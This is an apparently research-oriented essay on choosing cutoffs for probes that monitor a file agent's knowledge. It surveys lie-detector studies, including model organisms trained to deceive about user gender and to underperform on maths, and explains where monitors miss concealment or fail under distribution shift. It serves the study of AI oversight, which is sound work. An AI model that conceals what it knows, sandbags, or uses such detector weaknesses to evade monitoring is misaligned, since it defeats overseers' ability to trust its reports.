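| 0.99 | 396 | 4 | 1.6% | 47.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 10 | 5.6% | 21.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 13.6% | 11.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 40 | 29.6% | 3.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 80 | 61.6% | 0.5% | 82.9% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 96 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |

Here α is the share of the 250 not-knowing deletions that the verifier labels "knows", and β is the share of the 750 knowing deletions that it labels "does not know". Four rules for choosing a cutoff are common, and on these numbers each of them picks a different one:

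- A fixed false-positive rate: take the lowest cutoff that keeps α within a budget. A budget of 2% gives 0.99.
- Youden's index: maximise the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which equals 1 − α − β. The maximum is 0.752, at a cutoff of 0.80.
- A precision target: take the lowest cutoff at which a given share of the "knows" labels is correct. A target of 90% gives 0.60.
- Minimum expected cost: put a price on each kind of error and minimise the total. With the prices worked out below, this gives 0.95.

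The same probe raises false alarms on nearly half of the legitimate deletions with the 2% budget, and lets almost 30% of the violations pass with the 90% precision target.

Checking that α is below a low limit also takes many labelled not-knowing cases. If none of n such cases is wrongly classified as "knows", the 95% upper confidence bound on α is about 3/n. Showing that α is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases.

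### Deriving a cutoff from costs

Let c<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a wrong "knows" label and c<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a wrong "does not know". At a step with calibrated score s, the label "knows" is wrong with probability 1 − s, so its expected cost is (1 − s)·c<sub>FP</sub>. The label "does not know" is wrong with probability s, at an expected cost of s·c<sub>FN</sub>. "Knows" is the cheaper label, or equally cheap, when

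(1 − s)·c<sub>FP</sub> ≤ s·c<sub>FN</sub>,  that is,  s ≥ c<sub>FP</sub> / (c<sub>FP</sub> + c<sub>FN</sub>).

For R1, suppose that rewriting a lost report takes the owner three hours, and that a copy exists in half the cases where the agent deletes without knowing of one. Passing a violation then loses the owner 90 minutes on average. A false alarm takes ten minutes, because the owner has to look at the archive. The cutoff is 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9, which in the table means accepting scores of 0.95 and above. Over the 1,000 deletions, the errors take 14 × 90 + 164 × 10 = 2,900 minutes of the owner's time, compared with 3,900 at either neighbouring cutoff.

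The deletion at step 5, with its calibrated score of 0.71, would raise an alarm at this cutoff. An owner who counts a false alarm as ten minutes lost and keeps the cutoff at 0.7 is in effect counting a missed violation as only 23 minutes lost.

The derivation assumes that the scores are calibrated on deletions and that correct labels take no time to handle. If the owner also spends ten minutes on every justified alarm, a passed violation takes only 80 minutes more than a caught one, and the cutoff falls to 0.89. The cutoff should also vary between files if the time lost to a mistake does. For K corrupt under R2, the worse mistake is a wrong "does not know", which calls for a low cutoff.

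Youden's index looks neutral, but it also implies a price. With π for the share of deletions where the agent knows, the expected cost per deletion is

(1 − π)·α·c<sub>FP</sub> + π·β·c<sub>FN</sub>.

Maximising Youden's index means minimising α + β, which is equivalent to minimising this cost when (1 − π)·c<sub>FP</sub> = π·c<sub>FN</sub>. Under the cost rule, that makes the cutoff exactly π. On calibrated scores, using the index therefore means accepting every step where the agent's probability of knowing is at least its average, π. In the table π is 0.75, which is why the index gave 0.80. For a careless agent that knows of a copy at only 20% of its deletions, the cutoff would be 0.2, and the verifier would approve deletions that are 80% likely to be violations.

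### When the rules agree

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how well the probe separates the two groups. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model variants arithmetic problems with two to four steps and inserted a wrong intermediate result into some of the contexts. Their probes detected the corrupted contexts with an AUC above 0.98. The study used three cutoffs: Youden's, the 99th percentile of the scores on clean contexts (a false-positive rate of 1%), and 0.7 times Youden's.

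On one Qwen model, Youden's cutoff was 0.595 and the 99th percentile cutoff was 0.584. Goel and colleagues call the percentile cutoff "conservative", but here it is slightly lower and so flags slightly more. Few scores fall between the two groups, so almost any cutoff in the gap gives the same labels. The third cutoff depends on Youden's, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed error rate or a fixed weighting of false positives against false negatives.

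The same probes could not predict whether the wrong value would spoil the final answer. Among corrupted contexts, their AUC for this was at chance, between 0.47 and 0.53. A cutoff with tiny error rates can therefore be nearly useless for a decision that depends on a different event. Goel and colleagues also tried two ways of acting on the detections. Regenerating the step before the flagged one made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score did better. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four answers and made none wrong, though four is a small number. The costs in the cost rule depend on what happens after the label is assigned, so a developer has to decide what will happen before choosing the cutoff.

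### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A developer can also minimise costs without calibrated scores, by putting weights directly on measured error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for probes that detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. "Positive" here means a harmful request. They measured error rates on separate validation sets and chose the cutoff with the lowest weighted average

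Σ w<sub>i</sub>·error<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>,

where w<sub>i</sub> is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions, such as how a well-known breach worked.

These weights apply to error rates, and ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks, so a single false alarm does not count ten times as much as a single missed attack. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a ratio of 50 to 5 would make a missed attack count about 100 times as much as a false alarm.

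Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. For the probe they selected, this cut the share of missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%, and the share of missed red-teaming prompts (attacks that another model had rewritten as stories) from 70% to 42%. False positives on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The weights also determined which of 100 training runs they kept, so the difference may not be due to the cutoff alone.

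The prompts used to set the cutoff were all short. On very long prompts, the error rates changed drastically, and the direction of the change depended on how the probe combined the scores of individual tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False positives on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
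| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token for each of 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest mean over a ten-token window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a prompt that long, so it barely affects a plain mean of the token scores. Taking the highest token score avoids this problem, but each additional token adds another chance of a stray high score. The selected probe averages scores over short windows and takes the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources.

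A file agent's context grows with every listing it reads, so a probe tested on ten-step traces may behave quite differently at step 300.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, using two cutoffs, τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub>. The probe labels a prompt harmless if its score is at most τ<sub>1</sub> and harmful if it is at least τ<sub>2</sub>. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between. To find the cutoffs, they started with every prompt going to Flash, then moved prompts from both ends of the score range to the probe, always choosing the end that added the least error per Flash call saved. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the inference cost. It sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or 3% according to an appendix. The cost saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because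 the error bars overlap.

The file agent's verifier could do the same with the deletion at step 5 and have a second model read the trace. It can also use the same two cutoffs to mark a band of labels that stay undecided. The second model helps most with the part of K copy that the text can settle, such as whether a listing showed the copy. The text doesn't show whether the agent took in that line.

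### Base rates and precision

Suppose a detector catches 73.2% of the cases that have some property and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't, and the property is present in 1% of cases. Among 10,000 cases, 100 have the property, and the detector flags about 73 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900. Only 73.2 of 172.2 detections are correct, or about 42%. In general, with π now standing for the share of cases that have the property,

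precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With the same two rates, precision would be 89% if the property were present in 10% of cases and nearly 99% if it were present in half. To reach 90% precision when only 1% of cases have the property, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%.

Under R1, this arithmetic applies to alarms. If the agent doesn't know of a copy in 1% of its deletions, and the verifier detects these violations at the rates above, most of the verifier's alarms are false. Only 27 of its roughly 9,800 "knows" labels are wrong, but those 27 are more than a quarter of the violations.

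### Tokens, replies and traces

The 73.2% figure is a corrected result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had reported that a linear probe for deception caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reimplemented that probe and could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

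The probe scores each token in a reply, and the average of these scores is the reply's score. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the cutoff should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless replies and took the 99th percentile. When the cutoff was set using reply scores, recall on a dataset of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

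Pooling tokens can make a cutoff too low. Suppose a developer has 980 harmless replies of 200 tokens each, in which no token scores above 0.4, and 20 harmless replies of five tokens each, in which every token scores 0.6. The short replies supply only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is at most 0.4. All 20 short replies exceed it, and the false-positive rate is at least 2%, double what the developer intended. Pooling can also make the cutoff too high, because a reply's average score varies less than the scores of single tokens. The developer can tell which effect is larger only by checking the cutoff on whole replies.

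R1 needs one label per deletion, so its developer should calibrate on one score per deletion. An owner who wants at most 5% of good traces to raise any alarm needs a different calculation, because a long trace has many chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) takes the most alarming score from each harmless unit of an agent's activity and sets the cutoff from those scores, with false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only if the units in deployment come from the same distribution as those in calibration.

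### Lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

Most of the work by Cooney and colleagues concerns whether lie detectors still work when a model lies because of its training. They tested four detectors:

- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the reply and the model's written reasoning, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. Ratings of 8 or more count as a detection.
- The Apollo probe is the corrected version of the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
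- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities of the answers.

For all but the judge, they set the cutoff so that it flagged 1% of replies to a collection of ordinary instructions called Alpaca.

They first used prompts to get 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie. The test used about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, given under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it believed the right answer. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

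For trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a problem that researchers want to study. These were of seven types and were based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type believes that the user is female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. To make each model organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, used it to collect replies to about 2,000 questions, had another model tidy the replies, and finetuned the model on them without the system prompt.

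The researchers also wanted evidence that these models believe what they deny, because a model can learn to recite a falsehood without believing the opposite. They found little such evidence for seven families of earlier organisms. For their own organisms, they kept only replies whose written reasoning included the hidden belief, then tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, when the model that believes its user is female translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. The organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks for one base model and 78% for the other. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

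| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index, so the Apollo probe's index fell from 0.70 to 0.04. The judge reached 0.82 on trained lies, but it reads the reasoning, and the researchers had selected these replies because the reasoning revealed the belief.

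The Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 on trained lies means that it still scored a random lie above a random honest reply 75% of the time. Part of the problem is therefore that the cutoff from Alpaca no longer falls between the two groups. A new cutoff would help, but if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.75 would limit balanced accuracy to about 0.68.

To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the system prompt about the user's gender instead of training it to hold the belief. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was again at chance, although its AUC was 0.68, so it generalises poorly to this kind of lie even without finetuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that finetuning caused its decline. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence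 claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful as one tool among several in an audit. None of the models had been trained to evade the detectors, and such training might make detection harder still.

Incorrect labels are another source of error. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check an earlier dataset in which models gave wrong answers under pressure, and it marked 34% of the "lie" labels as incorrect. If all those labels were incorrect, even a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

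### From a lie to a knowledge atom

"Positive" in these results means that the model is lying, which Cooney and colleagues define as making a false statement while believing it to be false. If the file agent writes "copy fine" in its status line and a detector correctly flags this as a lie, then the copy is corrupt and the agent believes that it is. K corrupt also requires that the belief rest on good evidence, such as a failed test earlier in the trace. A correct detection therefore strongly supports the label "knows" and, because the agent did not report the damage, a finding that it violated R2.

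A developer can conclude very little when the detector finds no lie, and in particular can't conclude that the agent doesn't know about the damage. The agent may have written "copy fine" because it never noticed the damage. But it may also have reported the damage truthfully, in which case it knows and isn't lying. Or it may have left the status line blank, which gives the detector no statement to assess.

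A lie detector is almost no use for K copy. It would help only if the agent denied the existence of a copy it knew about, and an agent about to delete a file has little reason to do that.

### The choice of training prompts

Two probes for the same property can have very different error rates. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations on the same factual statement under two system prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. The probes differed in their pair of prompts, statements, layer and choice of tokens. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

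On ten test datasets, the default prompts had an average AUC of 0.689. The researchers used separate validation data to choose the best single prompt pair, which reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose and scored each pair on the same data. On one dataset, where models face pressure to lie about facts they know, the default prompts had an AUC of 0.374, so honest replies mostly scored higher than lies. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave a truthful but damaging answer, and the default probe flagged it as deceptive.

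On their own models, Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training prompts from Natarajan and colleagues. The median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, but for individual models it rose by as much as 0.08 or fell by as much as 0.13. An error rate therefore applies only to one probe, trained on particular prompts, on one model. A developer who trains a probe for K copy on contrasting prompts should measure α and β again after changing their wording. Natarajan and colleagues tested only conversations and question answering, so it is unknown how far their results apply to agents.

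### Whether a cutoff keeps its error rate

A cutoff also has to keep its error rate when the kind of text changes. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls this calibration transfer and warns that detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) may lose it when moved from curated test prompts to real conversations.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports moderate variation across types of text in how often responses exceeded a probe's cutoff. The cutoff was set so that 10% of responses to general text would exceed it, and the rate was also 10% on new text of the same kind. The rate was 3.8% on answers containing many numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions.

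The shift can be much larger. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for agents that scores text similarity and uses no probe. Its cutoff flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies for either of two models. When the request templates and source document format changed, it flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. Chance cannot explain either result, since zero false positives in 192 cases is compatible with a true rate only as high as about 1.6%. For the first model, moving to this stricter cutoff had also reduced the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

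### Which rates apply to the file agent

The cost rule and the formula for precision apply to any binary label, including knowledge labels, but the measured error rates do not carry over. The Gemini probes detect what a user is asking for, and the probes in the arithmetic study detect a wrong value in the context, whether or not the model is aware of it, so neither set detects what the agent knows. The 1% rate on Alpaca replies is for single answers to ordinary instructions, which are very different from a deletion command at the end of a long series of listings.

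The lie detectors come closest, for K corrupt at steps where the status line says "copy fine". Even at those steps, a developer should treat the published rates only as a warning. Under R2, the owner worries about an agent that conceals what it has noticed. If the agent learned to conceal in training, the relevant figures are those for trained lies, on which the best of the three activation and probability detectors had a Youden's index of 0.30.

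For R1, the developer has to measure α on deletions where the agent did not know of a copy, and β on deletions where it did, using folders and tools like the owner's. If the agent deletes without knowledge 1% of the time, finding 300 natural violations means labelling about 30,000 deletions. If that is too expensive, the developer can manufacture violations, for instance by removing the copy from a listing and rerunning the step. But manufactured violations may be easier to detect than natural ones, just as prompted lies were easier to detect than trained ones. They would also leave out the cases the probe is most likely to misclassify, such as lucky guesses and stale listings, unless the developer deliberately includes them.

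## Whether a score above a threshold behaves like knowledge

The owner's costs give a cutoff of 0.9 for K copy, but the formula G(delete → K copy) doesn't show that K is defined by a probability. Readers will take K to mean knowledge, and tools built for epistemic logic automatically apply the laws of knowledge to it. Philosophers have long asked whether human belief, if defined by a probability cutoff, can obey such laws.

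### The Lockean thesis

In 1992 Richard Foley gave the name "Lockean thesis" to the view that it is rational to believe a statement exactly when one's confidence in it is high enough. He found hints of the view in John Locke's discussion of degrees of assent. With P for the agent's confidence and t for a threshold between 0.5 and 1,

B p  if and only if  P(p) ≥ t.

Some versions require P(p) to exceed t. The version above matches the verifier's rule, which accepts a score equal to the threshold.

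Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, develop Foley's threshold view and use two paradoxes to work out how belief and confidence fit together. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, objects that someone who believes A and believes B should be able to believe both together, which a fixed threshold does not guarantee. Shaffer, in *Foley's Threshold View of Belief and the Safety Condition on Knowledge*, argues against the view from a condition on knowledge. Keefe (2024) discusses the complaint that any threshold below 1 is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why it should be 0.75 and not 0.749, and considers a vague threshold as an alternative. The verifier's threshold of 0.9 is not arbitrary in this way, because it follows from the owner's costs. But because it reflects what a lost report costs the owner, it does not show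 where the agent's ignorance ends.

The thesis is about the agent's own confidence, and a language model may not have any. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities concern the next token, not how strongly it believes something, and that treating the probability of a sentence as the model's credence gives a value that is too low. A calibrated probe score expresses the developer's confidence about what the agent knows, not the agent's own confidence. The paradoxes still apply, because they depend only on the arithmetic of probabilities and thresholds.

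### Conjunctions and known implications

Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder of ten files, and for each file the probe returns 0.95 for "the agent knows that a second copy exists". At a threshold of 0.9, all ten labels are "knows". In epistemic logic, an agent that knows ten statements also knows their conjunction. But if the errors are independent, the probability that all ten labels are right is

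0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60.

If the verifier had one atom for "the agent knows that all ten copies exist" and scored it at that probability, it would label the atom "does not know". Three copies are enough to produce this label, since 0.95³ is 0.857.

The errors may well not be independent. If the agent reads all ten names from the same listing, one garbled listing could make all ten labels wrong together, in which case all ten would be right up to 95% of the time. If no two errors ever coincide, all ten are right only half the time. A developer who doesn't know how the errors overlap can rely only on the lower bound, which for n statements at score s is 1 − n(1 − s).

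Closure under known implication fails in a similar way. Take the statements "the archive holds a file named report.pdf" and "if it does, a second copy exists", and suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| What the archive holds | Probability |
|---|---|
| A real copy named report.pdf | 0.84 |
| A different document with that name | 0.08 |
| Nothing with that name | 0.08 |

The first statement and the implication each have a probability of 0.92. The implication is false only when the archive holds a different document. Both probabilities are above 0.9, but the conclusion that a second copy exists has a probability of only 0.84.

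Inference from a single premise is safer, because if p logically entails q, then q is at least as probable as p and passes any threshold that p passes. Any set of premises can be combined into one conjunction, so inference from several premises can fail only when their conjunction falls below the threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) states that a set of Lockean beliefs is closed under deduction if and only if it is closed under conjunction.

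Probe scores lack even the single-premise guarantee, because a probe scores each statement from that statement's own activations. A probe could return 0.93 for "the archive holds an identical copy of report.pdf" and 0.88 for "a second copy of report.pdf exists", although the first entails the second.

### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that a threshold can also lead to inconsistent beliefs. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. A Lockean believer with a threshold of 0.99 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one ticket will win, because that is certain. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true, even though no two of them contradict each other.

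Suppose the file agent's backup log reports that exactly one of 100 archived files is damaged, without naming it, and the owner allows the agent to delete an original only if it knows that the archived version is intact. If the developer trained the probe on whether archived files are intact, a well-calibrated score for each file is 0.99. At a threshold of 0.99, the verifier approves all 100 deletions, and the owner is certain to lose a file. As predictions that the files are intact, the labels are 99% accurate, which matches the scores. But on the usual view of lotteries, a ticket holder doesn't know before the draw that her ticket will lose, however long the odds. On that view, the agent doesn't know that any particular file is intact, so all 100 "knows" labels are wrong.

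The higher the threshold, the more statements a set must contain before they can all pass and still be inconsistent. If n statements cannot all be true, at least one is always false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. If each statement has a probability of at least t, this sum is at most n(1 − t). The set therefore needs at least 1/(1 − t) members, which is ten at a threshold of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. In particular, p and ¬p cannot both pass a threshold above 0.5 if their probabilities add up to 1. Scores assigned separately need not meet that condition, and the probe described earlier, whose accuracy collapsed on negated sentences, shows that this problem occurs in practice.

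In David Makinson's preface paradox, the author of a long book believes every claim in it, but apologises in the preface for the errors that surely remain. Her beliefs are inconsistent, yet her position looks sensible, so it is hard to dismiss the inconsistency as a mistake in her reasoning. The same problem arises if the file agent ends its work with a report of 300 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.951. At a threshold of 0.95, the verifier would label all 300 statements as known, and also the statement that at least one of them is false.

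### Dropping closure or raising the threshold

Defenders of the Lockean thesis usually give up closure under conjunction, accepting that a rational person may believe each claim in the book without believing that all of them are true. Many see this as a problem for people, because arguments normally combine several beliefs. It is much less of a problem for a verifier, because the checker rarely has to derive new knowledge, and if a requirement mentions a conjunction, the developer can score that conjunction separately.

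Another reply is to raise the threshold to t = 1. Both paradoxes then disappear, because a conjunction of any number of certainties is also certain. Keefe says a central motivation for this view is that it avoids arbitrariness. Leitgeb rejects it, arguing that people can believe things without being certain of them. This threshold is unworkable for a verifier. A logistic probe's output is always below 1, so no label would ever be "knows". Isotonic regression can return exactly 1, but in the earlier example it did so based on a single labelled step.

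A threshold slightly below 1 still fails when there are enough statements. Ten independent statements at 0.995 have a joint probability of 0.951, but in a fair 200-ticket lottery with one winner, each ticket has a 0.995 probability of losing, so a threshold of 0.995 accepts that every ticket will lose even though one must win. If the number of statements has a known limit, such a threshold may be enough. In *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021) defend an answer to the preface paradox called quasi-dogmatism, which keeps both high probability and belief in long conjunctions. A developer who knows that no folder has more than ten files could similarly require 0.995 for each file, which guarantees at least 0.95 for all ten even if their errors never coincide.

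### Leitgeb's stability condition

Leitgeb keeps both the threshold and closure, and gives up the freedom to choose the threshold in advance. His condition concerns how a statement's probability holds up when new information arrives. Treating a statement X as the set of possible worlds where it is true, X is P-stable to degree r if and only if

P(X | Y) > r  for every Y with P(Y) > 0 that is compatible with X.

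So the probability of X has to stay above r whatever the agent learns, unless it learns something that rules X out. *The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) presents the full theory in a journal article.

With r = 0.5 and finitely many worlds, a statement X with a probability below 1 is stable exactly when each of its worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside X combined. This is because the most damaging information compatible with X leaves open only one world of X and every world outside it. Leitgeb's example has seven worlds with probabilities 0.54, 0.342, 0.058, 0.03994, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.00006.

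| Worlds in X | P(X) | Least probable world in X | Total outside X | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 | yes |
| 1–2 | 0.882 | 0.342 | 0.118 | yes |
| 1–3 | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.06 | no |
| 1–4 | 0.97994 | 0.03994 | 0.02006 | yes |

Leitgeb proves that Lockean beliefs are closed under logic exactly when the threshold equals the probability of a stable set. With a threshold of 0.882, every statement the agent believes contains worlds 1 and 2, so their conjunctions do too. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would believe "world 1, 2 or 3" (0.94) and "world 1, 2 or 4" (0.922), but not their conjunction, "world 1 or 2" (0.882). In a fair lottery, the only stable set contains every ticket, so the agent believes only that some ticket will win. Leitgeb considers this sensible caution, because the probabilities provide no reason to single out any ticket. In the archive with one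 damaged file, the verifier would then approve no deletions, which seems right.

Applying the theory to probe scores is harder. The verifier would need a probability for every combination of statements (1,024 for ten files) and would have to recompute the threshold whenever a score changed. A file's label can also change because somebody put an unrelated file in the folder. Suppose again that the statements are independent and each has a probability of 0.95. With 13 files, the world in which all the copies exist has a probability of 0.513, more than all other worlds combined, so it is a stable set and the agent can count as believing in every copy. With 14 files, that probability falls to 0.488. For each copy, every remaining stable set then includes a world where that copy is missing, so the agent believes in none of the 14 copies. If r is raised to 0.9, this happens at the third file.

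Consistency also reduces accuracy here. With 13 files, the agent may believe the whole conjunction, even though it is false almost half the time. An owner about to lose a folder would rather have labels that are each reliable, even if they occasionally contradict one another.

### Measuring stability inside language models

Leitgeb's condition can also serve as a measure of belief stability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested how well a model's beliefs hold up alongside everything else it does not reject. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The first two beliefs would have the same score, but the one about Oslo would be more fragile.

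The experiments covered 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and used statements from three domains: where cities are, what drugs treat, and what words mean. Each domain has true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. A probe returns calibrated probabilities that a statement is True, False or Neither. The model counts as believing the statement if True is the most probable, and as suspending belief if Neither is.

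Dies and colleagues set the threshold only after this classification, using the lowest True probability among the model's own beliefs. Because there are three classes, the threshold can be well below 0.5. It ranged from 0.357 to 0.557 and was below 0.5 in 20 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. These values are unsuitable as cutoffs for a verifier because they are meant to mark the boundary of the model's beliefs and don't guarantee any error rate.

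The graded stability of a belief P is the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which the probability of P given x stays above the threshold. To estimate this probability, the researchers joined the two statements as "Given x, P." and trained a second three-class probe on such sentences. A sentence counts as neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise takes the truth value of P. They did this for nearly 30 million pairs.

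Beliefs about cities were the most stable on average, with a median score of 0.88 across models, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for drugs. In the median model, a belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability (R² of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the domain). A high score for K copy is therefore weak evidence that the agent would still count as knowing after reading ten more log entries. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile in different models, though some of this agreement may come from testing every model on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

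Dies and colleagues also checked whether the scores for P, x and "Given x, P." could come from a single probability distribution, which requires four inequalities to hold. For example, the conditional sentence can only be false where P is false, so its probability of False must not exceed P's. In every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four inequalities, which rounding noise does not explain. The inequality for False failed in 45% to 94% of pairs, depending on the model and domain, so putting "Given x" in front of a belief systematically moved probability towards False.

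The violations were mostly small. To make the scores coherent, the researchers had to change each probability by a root-mean-square average of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for word definitions (medians across models). They call this approximate coherence, which seems a fair description of the scores, but corrections this small can still change labels. At a threshold of 0.9, lowering a score of 0.93 by 0.06 changes its label from "knows" to "does not know". Dies and colleagues warn that a small distance from coherence doesn't show that stability scores would survive the correction. They also tested coherence only one pair at a time, and a set of scores can be coherent in every pair without being coherent as a whole.

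A second method estimated the conditional probability from sentences of the form "x and P", but reversing the order to "P and x" changed the estimates. This matters for any logic, because logic treats the two orders as equivalent while a language model processes them as different texts. The two methods broadly agreed on which beliefs were more stable, but the second gave almost every belief a near-perfect score.

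To test behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then pushed back three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced", and measured how much the probability of its first answer moved. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations. However, the confidence interval for the difference was wholly positive in only 11 combinations, wholly negative in one, and included zero in the other 24. The median differences were small, between 0.011 and 0.026.

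The direction is consistent enough to take seriously, but the combinations share models and statements, so they are not 36 independent confirmations. With the second estimate, the share fell to 72.2%. Stability seems to be a real property of these models' representations, but only loosely tied to what the models do under pressure. It is also not knowledge, since a false belief can be perfectly stable, and Dies and colleagues stress that resisting all counterevidence does not make a model reliable.

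### Checking the truth of p against the logs

The only law of knowledge that a verifier can enforce from outside is that whatever is known must be true. At a threshold of 0.9, up to 10% of a calibrated probe's "knows" labels can be wrong, and in some of these cases p itself is false. The verifier can exclude those cases by checking the file server's records at the moment of deletion and accepting K copy only if the probe's label is "knows" and the records show a copy. The combined label satisfies K p → p as long as the records are right.

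What it detects, even with a perfect probe for what the model represents, is true belief. Two cases show the difference:

- **The lucky guess.** This is the earlier case where the agent guesses correctly from the folder's name, "backup", without looking in the archive.
- **The outdated listing.** The agent lists the archive at nine and sees the copy. At ten another process removes it, and at eleven a scheduled backup puts a new one there. At noon the agent deletes the original, relying on the listing from nine.

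In both cases the agent correctly believes that the copy exists, but few philosophers would say that the agent knows this. The outdated listing is the more instructive case because the agent had good evidence. It resembles Bertrand Russell's example of a person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963 as counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

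Each further condition the verifier adds removes some of these cases.

| Case | Copy exists | Probe says "knows" | Listing in the trace | Archive unchanged since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | yes | yes | no | – |
| Outdated listing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Current, accurate listing | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Requiring a listing in the trace rules out a lucky guess, and requiring that nobody has changed the archive since the listing rules out an outdated listing. But even if the archive is unchanged, the listing might come from a stale cache that happens to match it. A fixed list of conditions is unlikely to cover every such case. The safety condition named in the title of Shaffer's paper is a more general test. Roughly, a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. A developer could approximate this test by rerunning the agent in similar situations where there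 is no copy, for example with an empty folder called "backup", and checking whether the label is still "knows".

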